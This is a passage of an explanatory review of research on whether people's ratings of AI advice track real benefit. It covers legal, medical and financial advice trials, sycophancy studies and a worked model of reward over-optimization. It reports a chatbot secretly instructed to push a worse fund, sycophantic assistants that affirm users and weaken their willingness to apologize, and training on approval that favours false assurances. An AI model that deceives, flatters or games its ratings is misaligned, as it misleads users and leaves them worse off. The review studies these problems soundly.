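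Labels also affect how people rate legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT and three UK lawyers answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Each participant read nine answers from each source and rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Fifty people who didn't know the source gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. A second group of 78 also preferred ChatGPT, by 7.08 to 6.82. If people's preferences follow a bell curve, about 71% of the first group and 64% of the second favoured ChatGPT.

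Another 50 people saw who had written each answer, and they rated the two sources about the same (7.42 for ChatGPT and 7.30 for the lawyers). Showing the source seems mainly to have raised the lawyers' ratings, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. In a third experiment, people asked to guess the source did better than chance. Lay people can therefore notice some difference between a lawyer's writing and ChatGPT's, but without a label they don't treat it as a reason to prefer the lawyer.

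Schneiders and colleagues measured people's willingness to act on advice, but nobody in the experiments had to act, so the results don't measure uptake or legal outcomes. They also did not grade the answers for accuracy, so their results can't show whether people preferred the worse advice.

In one of their cases, a homeowner wanted to build a metal fence, but the council had refused permission and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised the homeowner to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits normally needs no planning permission and that these rules don't restrict its material or colour, though a conservation area or a listed building can be an exception. If the lawyer is right and no exception applies, a homeowner who trusts ChatGPT and complies gives up the metal fence unnecessarily. To compare the two advisers properly, researchers would need to find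 out what happened to the fence.

### How accurate medical advice gets lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can make use of a model that can give the right answer. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

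The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, a language model that can search the internet. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants had to say which service they needed and name the conditions they had considered.

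When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the AI users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate of up to about 48%.

GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time on its own but only 65.7% of the time in conversations with users, a drop of 29 percentage points. The share of users who named a relevant condition in their final answer was lower by at least another 31 points.

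Much of the first loss came from information that users left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. One person given a gallstones scenario did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also made mistakes. In a scenario about bleeding around the brain, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly advised that person to seek emergency care, but it advised the other to lie down in a dark room. The sudden onset was an important detail, but a good doctor would have asked about it.

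People then had trouble choosing among the suggestions they received. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

For a patient, choosing the right service matters more than naming the condition, because someone who reaches the hospital in time doesn't need to know the diagnosis. Participants chose the right service about 43% of the time, with no detectable difference between AI users and the control group. The models alone did so 56.3% of the time. Using AI made people worse at naming the condition but did not detectably change which service they chose. The control group had search engines, so the trial does not show whether AI is better than no help.

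The participants' lack of medical training can't be the whole explanation. Bean and colleagues cite studies in which doctors working with AI also performed worse than the AI alone.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether their users will do better. That probably depends on how the models have improved. A model that asks about missing symptoms could recover much of the accuracy lost when users leave them out. Greater medical knowledge alone would not supply missing details, such as when a headache started.

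Developers can't rely on simulated patients to show how well people will do with a model's help. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model that played the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. How well simulated patients did in a scenario also didn't predict how well real participants did in it.

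### When the chatbot has the facts and promotes the wrong choice

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave the chatbot all the information it needed and designed the task so that the cost of a bad choice was easy to calculate.

Participants invested a fixed amount *x*, out of 100 units of experimental money, in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value. If *G* stands for the growth of the index over the whole period, the funds pay:

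- fund A: (*x* − 2) × 0.91 × *G*
- fund B: (*x* − 6) × 0.97 × *G*

Both payments include the same *G*, so the better fund depends only on *x*, regardless of how the market moves. A is better for amounts up to 66, and B is better for amounts of 67 or more. Someone who invests all 100 units gets 91.18 × *G* from B and 89.18 × *G* from A, so choosing A costs them about 2.2% of their final savings. On a pension pot of £50,000, that would be about £1,100.

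The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which identified the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally. But in the experiment, they instructed it to promote a randomly chosen fund, without telling investors. Other investors received advice from people who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund. The table shows the share of investors who chose the better fund.

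| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as a bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The chatbot could raise that share by more than 20 percentage points or lower it by almost 30, depending on its instructions. Investors who thought the chatbot came from their bank knew that the bank might profit from their choice, but this made no detectable difference. The comparison with professional advisers is less certain because only 200 investors received their advice.

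Even the group that chose well without advice was easy to mislead. Among people who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one. Those who invested less had more to gain from good advice. Only 28.1% chose the better fund without advice, compared with 74.4% when the neutral chatbot promoted it.

Uptake was much higher here than in the medical trial. The chatbot already had the fees and the amount invested, so users had no details to leave out, and they only had to choose between two names. Real financial advice is usually closer to the medical case, because the adviser first has to find out what the client wants. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Takayanagi and others, in which language-model advisers could recommend unsuitable investments when they did not find out the client's preferences.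 They also cite Choukhmane and others, who found that how good the outcome is depends partly on the questions users ask.

### How far ratings tracked quality

Investors rated their satisfaction with the advice from 1 to 5. They gave the neutral chatbot 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one, a statistically significant difference. They gave the bank's chatbot 3.98 and 3.76, respectively. A developer who used satisfaction to choose between the two versions of either chatbot would therefore have kept the version that promoted the better fund.

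However, a developer who saw only the 3.75 would have had little reason to worry. Investors were less satisfied with human advisers without financial training, who averaged 3.55. Yet roughly 64% of all these advisers' clients chose the better fund, including those whose adviser promoted the worse one. Only 34% of investors chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted the worse one. This looks like a ranking gap, but it needs a proper test because the experiment was not designed to compare these published averages.

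The difference in satisfaction between good and bad advice may also come entirely from people who saw through the bad advice. Suppose everyone who followed the neutral chatbot rated it 4.28 on average, whether it was right or wrong, and everyone who rejected its advice rated it 2.75. The averages would then be:

- better fund promoted: 87.2% × 4.28 + 12.8% × 2.75 ≈ 4.08
- worse fund promoted: 65.6% × 4.28 + 34.4% × 2.75 ≈ 3.75

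These match the published figures. The real ratings may not divide this way, but the example shows that average satisfaction can fall when advice gets worse, even if the people it misleads are as pleased as ever. A developer watching the average would then notice the problem only if enough users did. With a more persuasive chatbot, fewer users would reject the bad advice, so the average would fall less while more people chose the worse fund.

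Participants in Bean and colleagues' medical trial tended to be more confident in their choice of service when it was correct. But those who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they had been worse at naming relevant conditions.

That result doesn't establish a ranking gap, because the question was about language models in general and most of the control group had not used one in the trial. To compare approval with accuracy directly, the researchers would have needed a rating of the help each person received, including help from search engines.

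Greubel and colleagues sensibly suggest that unusually low satisfaction ratings for financial advice could trigger a human review, while a separate check compares the recommended product with cheaper equivalents. The second check would catch mistakes that users never notice, such as the missed tax deduction.

### Written scenarios and real stakes

Most of this evidence is limited because it comes from people who were not ill, in a legal dispute or investing their savings. The studies also differ in how many of the four links they measured.

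| Study | Accuracy | Approval | Uptake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | Doctors' grades | Trust and satisfaction | Stated intention only | No |
| Schneiders and colleagues | No | Confidence in acting on the advice | Stated willingness only | No |
| Bean and colleagues | Models tested alone | Confidence; willingness to recommend language models | Conditions named and service chosen | Right or wrong choice in a scenario |
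| Greubel and colleagues | Known from the fees | Satisfaction | Fund chosen | Small cash payment |

Real patients might do better than the participants in the medical trial, because they feel their symptoms instead of reading about them and have a strong reason to keep asking questions. But fear or pain might make them do worse, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios leave out urgency and stress. We don't know which effect is larger, so the figure of 34.5% is a poor estimate of how often real patients would identify their condition.

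Paying people for good decisions only partly solves the problem. In the fund experiment, choosing the worse fund cost a participant who invested *x* units an average of |0.06*x* − 4| times the expected growth factor of about 11.1. That was about 34 units at the minimum investment of 15, and less for most people. Participants received £1 for every 400 units, so a wrong choice cost at most about 9 pence on average. People choosing a real pension might check the chatbot's claims with a calculator or ask someone else, but few would do so for 9 pence.

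Defenders of these studies reply that real outcomes take time to appear and partly reflect who chooses to consult a chatbot, and that most headaches get better regardless of the advice. Researchers also can't ethically give real patients advice they know to be dangerous.

Serious cases are also rare, so field trials have to be very large. Suppose 1% of people who ask about a headache have a dangerous condition, and assistant X wrongly keeps 10% of those with the condition at home while assistant Y keeps 5%. A field trial would need about 47,000 users of each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Researchers who use written scenarios can give every participant a dangerous case, so they need only about 430 people per group.

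This is a good argument for using scenarios to find dangerous failures before release. Bean and colleagues want developers to use them this way, then move to more realistic tests once assistants do well. Comparisons between groups are also more reliable than the raw percentages, since everyone in a trial faces the same artificial stakes. But the argument doesn't show that people whose own money or health is at risk would give similar ratings. They may be more suspicious of a confident answer, or more grateful for one.

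Researchers could, however, start with real outcomes that are quick and easy to record. An appeal against a parking fine, for example, ends in an official decision, so they could study it the same way as the tenants' deposit disputes. If they also had a lawyer grade the advice and checked whether the motorist used it, they would cover all four links in the same people.

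## Personal advice, feeling helped and later well-being

Unlike an appeal against a parking fine, a conversation about a marriage or a career usually doesn't end in an official decision. To find out whether personal advice helped, researchers have to ask people later what they did and how they are doing.

### Advice that people followed

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a trial of personal advice from GPT-4o. The advice group discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, because the chatbot made suggestions about hobbies too.

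The advice group did not end up feeling better than the control group, which chatted about hobbies. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and social life into a single score. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the control group, perhaps because problems are less pleasant to discuss than hobbies. At follow-up the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). One unit on such a score is usually about one standard deviation, so any advantage of personal advice over a chat about hobbies was tiny at most.

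Dangerous advice is unlikely to be the reason. A second model screened every reply and replaced any it flagged. After checking the flagged replies, the researchers judged only 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. More likely, as with advice about a deposit dispute, one short conversation has too little effect for a general measure of well-being to detect.

Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. People may still care whether the advice makes sense. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

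### Why the followers did better

In the advice group, the well-being of people who followed the chatbot's suggestions had improved by 0.11 more by follow-up than that of those who didn't (interval 0.06 to 0.15). In the hobby group, the difference was 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28).

Comparing the two groups as a whole helps to narrow down the explanation:

- If personal advice helps people who follow it and hobby suggestions do nothing, the advice group should have finished ahead by 75.6% × 0.11, or about 0.08. The interval stops at 0.04, so this is unlikely.
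- If following any suggestion helps equally, the advice group should have finished ahead by only (75.6% − 59.5%) × 0.11, or about 0.02. The trial was too small to detect that, so we can't rule it out.

However, the timing suggests that much of the followers' advantage did not come from following advice. By the end of the 20-minute conversation, before they could have acted on any advice, people who would later follow it had improved by 0.05 more than the others, and by 0.13 more in the hobby group. They may have been readier to change, or they may tend to give positive answers, both about whether they followed advice and about how they feel. Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice.

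The researchers randomly assigned half of the advice group to a chatbot that could see their personal details and questionnaire answers. This raised the share who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and raised well-being at follow-up by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08). The extra followers can't account for that gain, because they made up only about 4% of the group and each would have had to improve by more than a whole unit. If the gain is real, the personal details must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the conversation itself more useful. Even so, people with the personalized chatbot had about the same well-being at follow-up as those who had talked about hobbies.

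Right after the conversation, participants had also rated the advice. Those who said they intended to follow it were more likely to do so, as were those who found it surprising. Ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not further help predict whether people followed it. But all these ratings went into one statistical model, so finding the advice valuable may still have mattered by strengthening people's intention to follow it. A developer could use the ratings to predict whether people will follow advice, but not whether following it will benefit them.

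At follow-up, participants said whether the advice they followed had made them feel better, and the two groups gave similar answers. People acted on personal advice more often than on hobby suggestions, but it helped them no more, according to both their later ratings and the questionnaires. This trial is therefore not an example of a ranking gap.

### Assistants that take the user's side

Approval and benefit conflict more clearly when an assistant sides with users regardless of what they have done. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to no AI or to one of three assistants running on the same version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic assistant affirmed the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one raised counterarguments. Over three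 weeks, people with an assistant had 12 conversations about situations where they might be making a mistake, such as neglecting their sleep or ending a friendship.

People who used the sycophantic assistant found the conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one did. They also felt better afterwards and more strongly intended to act on the advice. But they rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and the researchers found no difference in how good or bad they generally felt.

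Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends and families. In the neutral group, people rated feeling understood by other people 0.56 points higher than feeling understood by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points, and people with a smaller difference tended to be less satisfied with their social lives. These results fit the explanation, but someone whose friends are poor listeners would also have a small difference and be less satisfied, without any influence from a chatbot.

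The result for social satisfaction needs a replication before anyone relies on it. The researchers had registered it in advance as an exploratory outcome, separate from their four main ones. On three of those four, the sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ detectably:

- how understood people felt by others
- their intellectual humility
- how favourably they rated themselves against the average person

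The fourth outcome was whether people would rather take personal advice from the chatbot or from those close to them. Both groups still preferred friends and family, but the sycophantic group's preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale. The researchers adjusted for comparing several assistants but not for measuring many outcomes, so the difference in social satisfaction could be due to chance.

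The evidence that people like sycophantic assistants is stronger. In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, unlabeled, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

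Ratings therefore depend heavily on how the question is worded. In another of these experiments, 391 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. Those who used the sycophantic one gave much higher ratings for recognizing their strengths (*d* = 0.73) but about the same ratings for practical advice and new perspectives (*d* = 0.07). A developer who asked only which assistant people wanted to keep talking to would pick the sycophantic one, even though questions about the quality of the information would give no reason to prefer it.

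Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how affirmation affects people in a quarrel. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In the most realistic, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. People with the affirming assistant were surer that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. But they rated its responses 0.46 points higher and were more inclined to use it again. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves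 in someone else's quarrel, and affirmation reduced their willingness to make amends by 1.0 and 1.5 points.

Whether this harmed people depends on who was at fault. In the imagined quarrels, forum readers had blamed the person, so that person probably owed an apology. Nobody judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Participants also stated their intentions minutes after the conversation, so we don't know whether anyone apologized or any relationships recovered.

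Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral assistant, because people often read neutral replies as mild approval. The 0.49-point difference could therefore mean that affirmation made people less willing to apologize, that criticism made them more willing, or both. Ibrahim and colleagues compared affirmation with neutral replies in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. A single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that criticism accounts for part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, although blaming someone less is not the same as being willing to apologize.

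### A chatbot that people liked and that helped

An assistant that people like can also benefit them. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné found this for their career-coaching chatbot, which users liked, in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*. Two weeks after setting their goals, participants rated statements such as "I feel like I am on track with my goal plan" from 1 to 7. Those who had used the chatbot averaged 3.45, compared with 3.02 for those who had no support (*d* = 0.33).

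People who answered the written questionnaire averaged 3.34, and the chatbot group's average was not detectably higher. The questionnaire group therefore showed about three-quarters of the chatbot group's advantage over people who received no support, although the questionnaire group's advantage could be due to chance. People initially preferred the chatbot to the questionnaire, but this preference was no longer detectable after two weeks, so their ratings of the two then matched their progress more closely.

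Dropout may have biased the results in favor of the questionnaire. The questionnaire took at least 20 minutes, and 53 of the 84 people who abandoned the first session had been assigned to it. If those who stayed were more persistent than average, they would probably have made more progress with any kind of help, which could hide a real advantage of the chatbot.

Across all three groups, people who were more willing to recommend their method at the start reported more progress later (a correlation of 0.30). Judging by the published averages, only about an eighth of that association comes from differences between the groups. The rest comes from differences between people who received the same help. Those who were already keen on their goals may have been more positive about both their method and their progress.

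### Better or worse than what?

People can approve of a chatbot whether it harms them, helps them or makes no difference. The same chatbot can have more than one of these effects, depending on what it is compared with.

| Study | Comparison | Ratings favoured | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral assistant | Sycophantic | Lower social satisfaction |
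| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming or disapproving assistant | Affirming | Less willingness to repair a conflict |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice or hobby chat | Neither, at follow-up | No detectable difference in well-being |
| Schimpf and colleagues | Chatbot or written questionnaire | Chatbot, at first | No detectable difference in progress |
| Schimpf and colleagues | Chatbot or no support | Chatbot | More progress |

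The goal-setting chatbot helped people who would otherwise have had no support, but someone who already has a good questionnaire may gain nothing by switching. A company that accurately reported only the comparison with no support could still mislead that person.

In the two sycophancy studies, "harm" means a worse outcome than with another assistant, so neither study shows that a sycophantic assistant leaves people worse off than having no assistant. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the group without AI did not take the surveys that measured social satisfaction. Cheng and colleagues had no group without advice.

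Of the two results with no detectable difference, the one for well-being is more informative. Its interval rules out an advantage of more than about 0.04 standard deviations over a hobby chat, which is good evidence that personal advice added little or nothing by that measure. The goal-setting trial was too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile advantage over the questionnaire.

### Chosen and assigned support

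In all these trials, researchers decided what help people got, whereas people normally choose for themselves. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the help from the effect of getting one's choice. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice, and told them which it was. The human listeners were other participants, who had the same instructions as the AI to be supportive and empathetic.

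Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. This matters for any company that reads its own users' ratings, because those users have chosen its product. Suppose a charity wants to replace its telephone helpline with a chatbot whose users rate it higher. Those ratings don't show how the people who still phone, and who may want a human voice, would feel about losing the helpline.

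Before the conversations, participants on average expected a person to be more supportive than an AI (*d* = 0.43) but also more judgmental (*d* = 0.71). Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, including those who had wanted a person. Shi and colleagues found a similar shift in a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to an AI every day. Their preferences moved away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

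Repeat use is a poor substitute for a rating, and a worse one for a measure of benefit. People who had wanted a human did not rate the AI's support as better than a human's, but talking to it made them more willing to use it again. Some may have sensibly corrected a belief that AI would be useless or unpleasant, while others may have got used to something convenient. Researchers would need later outcomes for both groups to tell which change benefited people.

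### Is feeling understood a benefit?

Someone who talks to an assistant after a bad day may want only to feel understood. If they say they do, they are reporting a benefit they have already received rather than predicting one, and nobody is better placed to judge. Feeling understood may be worth a great deal to someone with no one else to talk to, even if it changes nothing else.

But people usually also want the feeling of being understood to be accurate. An assistant instructed to agree can make users feel understood without understanding their situation, because it would have agreed with a different account too. If users later learned this, they might value the conversation less.

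In human relationships, feeling understood tends to go with other benefits, such as closer ties. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for similar effects in their three-week experiment. People with the sycophantic assistant felt increasingly understood by it. They felt no more understood by other people than the neutral group did, so the benefit seems to have been limited to their conversations with the assistant.

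Feeling helped may also do harm if it replaces a more useful conversation. In another experiment by the same team, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the assistants and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (*d* = 0.18). Someone who then doesn't call a friend may not hear from the one person who would have told them they were wrong. The three-week experiment found no drop in time spent with others, but people can see their friends as often as before and still stop asking them for advice.

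Researchers should therefore report feeling understood as a separate outcome. If they used the same answer as both the rating and the measure of benefit, the two could never differ, and an assistant that agreed with everyone would look ideal. Once the quarrel or decision is over, researchers could also ask people whether, knowing how it turned out, they would still have wanted comfort instead of disagreement. For those who say yes, the comfort itself was probably a benefit.

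## Why average agreement does not predict what optimization will do

In both the goal-setting trial and the fund experiment, higher ratings tended to go with better results. One could argue from findings like these that training an assistant to earn higher ratings will also make it benefit its users more.

The argument depends on an unstated assumption that the correlation between ratings and benefit will survive training. That correlation describes the mix of answers an assistant gives today. Training on ratings makes highly rated answers more common, and in the new mix the correlation may be weaker or even reversed.

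### An assistant with three kinds of answer

Suppose an assistant gives useful answers, plainly poor ones and, very rarely, false assurances, in which it tells a worried user that everything is fine when it isn't. Users therefore like the false assurances best, but end up worse off.

| Kind of answer | Share | Approval (1–5) | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Plainly poor | 49% | 2 | 0 |
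| False assurance | 1% | 5 | −1 |

Across these answers, approval and benefit correlate at 0.88, far above the 0.30 in the goal-setting trial. A developer who saw a correlation that high would have good reason to think ratings were safe to optimize.

A standard simplified model of training multiplies each answer's share by e^(λ*A*), where *A* is the answer's approval and λ is the optimization pressure, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. At λ = 1, if one answer is rated one point higher than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains that this formula is the exact solution of an idealized form of RLHF with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. A weaker penalty means a larger λ. Real training only approximates this solution.

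| λ | Useful | Plainly poor | False assurance | Mean approval | Mean benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 3.03 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 84.2% | 11.2% | 4.6% | 3.82 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 1.5% | 12.7% | 4.10 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 47.8% | 0.0% | 52.2% | 4.52 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 4.89 | −0.78 |

At first, training mostly replaces poor answers with useful ones, and both approval and benefit rise. Once the poor answers are nearly gone, training can raise approval further only by replacing useful answers with false assurances. Benefit peaks at about 0.81, near λ = 1.3, and drops below its starting level after about λ = 2.8. The high correlation came from the contrast between useful and poor answers, and training removes that contrast.

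The same thing happens without any training if a developer uses best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes *n* answers and the user sees only the one with the highest predicted rating. Mean benefit rises to 0.87 with five answers to choose from, but falls slightly below its starting value with 30. With 100 it is −0.27, because 63% of batches that large contain at least one false assurance.

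### Why the starting correlation fixes only the first step

Let *q* be the share of an answer after reweighting, and *B* its benefit. As λ increases, each share changes at the rate *q* × (*A* − mean *A*), so answers with above-average approval gain share and the rest lose it. Multiplying by *B* and adding up over all answers gives the rate at which mean benefit changes:

rate of change of mean *B* = sum of *q* × (*A* − mean *A*) × *B* = mean of (*A* × *B*) − (mean *A*) × (mean *B*)

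The right-hand side is the covariance of approval and benefit in the reweighted mix, which changes with λ. This covariance has the same sign as the correlation between approval and benefit in that mix. The covariance that a developer measures before training gives only the slope at λ = 0.

In the example, the starting covariance is 0.47, which predicts a gain in benefit of 0.047 at λ = 0.1. The actual gain is 0.046. At λ = 1, a straight-line forecast gives a mean benefit of 0.96, but the actual mean is 0.80. By λ = 2, the covariance has fallen to −0.20 and the correlation has fallen from 0.88 to −0.69.

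Replacing *B* with *A* in the same derivation gives the variance of approval, which can't be negative. Mean approval therefore never falls as optimization gets stronger, so a developer who watches only ratings sees steady progress.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the corresponding rule for soft best-of-n, a variant of best-of-n that usually picks a high-scoring answer but not always the top one. The best selection strength, if there is a peak, is where the covariance reaches zero.

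### The location of the errors

Developers often check a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the better of two answers. Approval is very accurate in the example. If we draw two answers of different kinds at random, the one with higher approval is also more beneficial 96% of the time.

A second assistant gives harmful answers far more often, but its users approve of them less. Half of its answers are useful and 39% are poor, with the same approval and benefit as before. The other 11% are harmful, with a benefit of −1 and an approval of 3.

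| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1%, rated 5 | 11%, rated 3 |
| Correlation of approval and benefit | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Pairs that approval ranks correctly | 96% | 85% |
| Mean benefit at λ = 0 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Mean benefit at λ = 4 | −0.04 | 0.99 |

Ratings of the second assistant look worse on both checks but are a much safer training target, because its mistakes are in answers that training makes rarer.

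*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy has a similar weakness in practice. The researchers trained ten reward models, each on preference data with a different share of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the truth and optimized assistants against the others. More accurate reward models tended to produce better assistants, with a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. But reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

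Wen and colleagues also tested which comparisons were most informative. Under PPO, a reward model's accuracy predicted the result better when the test pairs set high-ranked answers against middle-ranked ones. Under best-of-n, accuracy was a better predictor when the pairs set middle-ranked answers against low-ranked ones. They attribute the difference to PPO optimizing harder, which moves the assistant further into the range of high scores.

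Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and constructed a score that matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. As *n* grew, best-of-n first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, a well-tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about *n* = 50 onwards.

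Making the errors rarer delays the problem without removing it. In the first assistant, false assurances overtake useful answers at about λ = 3.9. If only one answer in a million were a false assurance, approval would rank almost every pair correctly, yet false assurances would still overtake useful answers at about λ = 13.1. Each tenfold reduction in their starting share raises the crossover point by only 2.3. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), which Wen and colleagues cite, Fluri and colleagues make the general point that low training error does not guarantee low regret, where regret is how far the optimized system falls short of the best one available.

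### Over-optimization in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of this pattern at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimized assistants against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

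The gold score rose and then fell as optimization continued. To measure how far an assistant had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of *q* × log(*q*/*p*) over all answers, where *p* is an answer's original share and *q* its new one. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score under best-of-n followed

gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

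where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. They chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve.

Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalizing KL divergence worked much like stopping optimization early. It did not improve the best gold score at a given KL distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

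The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on recorded preferences, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, and that nobody knew those rewards when choosing which pairs to compare. Then the gain in true reward cannot exceed

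σ × √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the chance that an answer is relevant to the prompt. Beyond a certain point, more optimization can't help without more comparisons, and the amount of optimization the data can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by only 37%.

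To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and much smaller proxies. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score closely followed the square root of log *M* (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). Log *M* itself fitted almost as well as its square root (0.990), while a straight line in *M* fitted badly (0.571), so these data don't establish the exact formula.

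All these experiments use a model in place of human raters and treat its judgments as the truth. They therefore show how optimization can fail to deliver even what raters want when the reward model has learned their preferences imperfectly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people may also choose answers that only appear to match their intentions, a problem their set-up leaves out. Collecting more immediate ratings helps reduce the reward model's errors, but it doesn't correct the raters' own misjudgments. In the three-answer example, benefit fell sharply even though the ratings were perfectly known.

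### Errors with heavy tails

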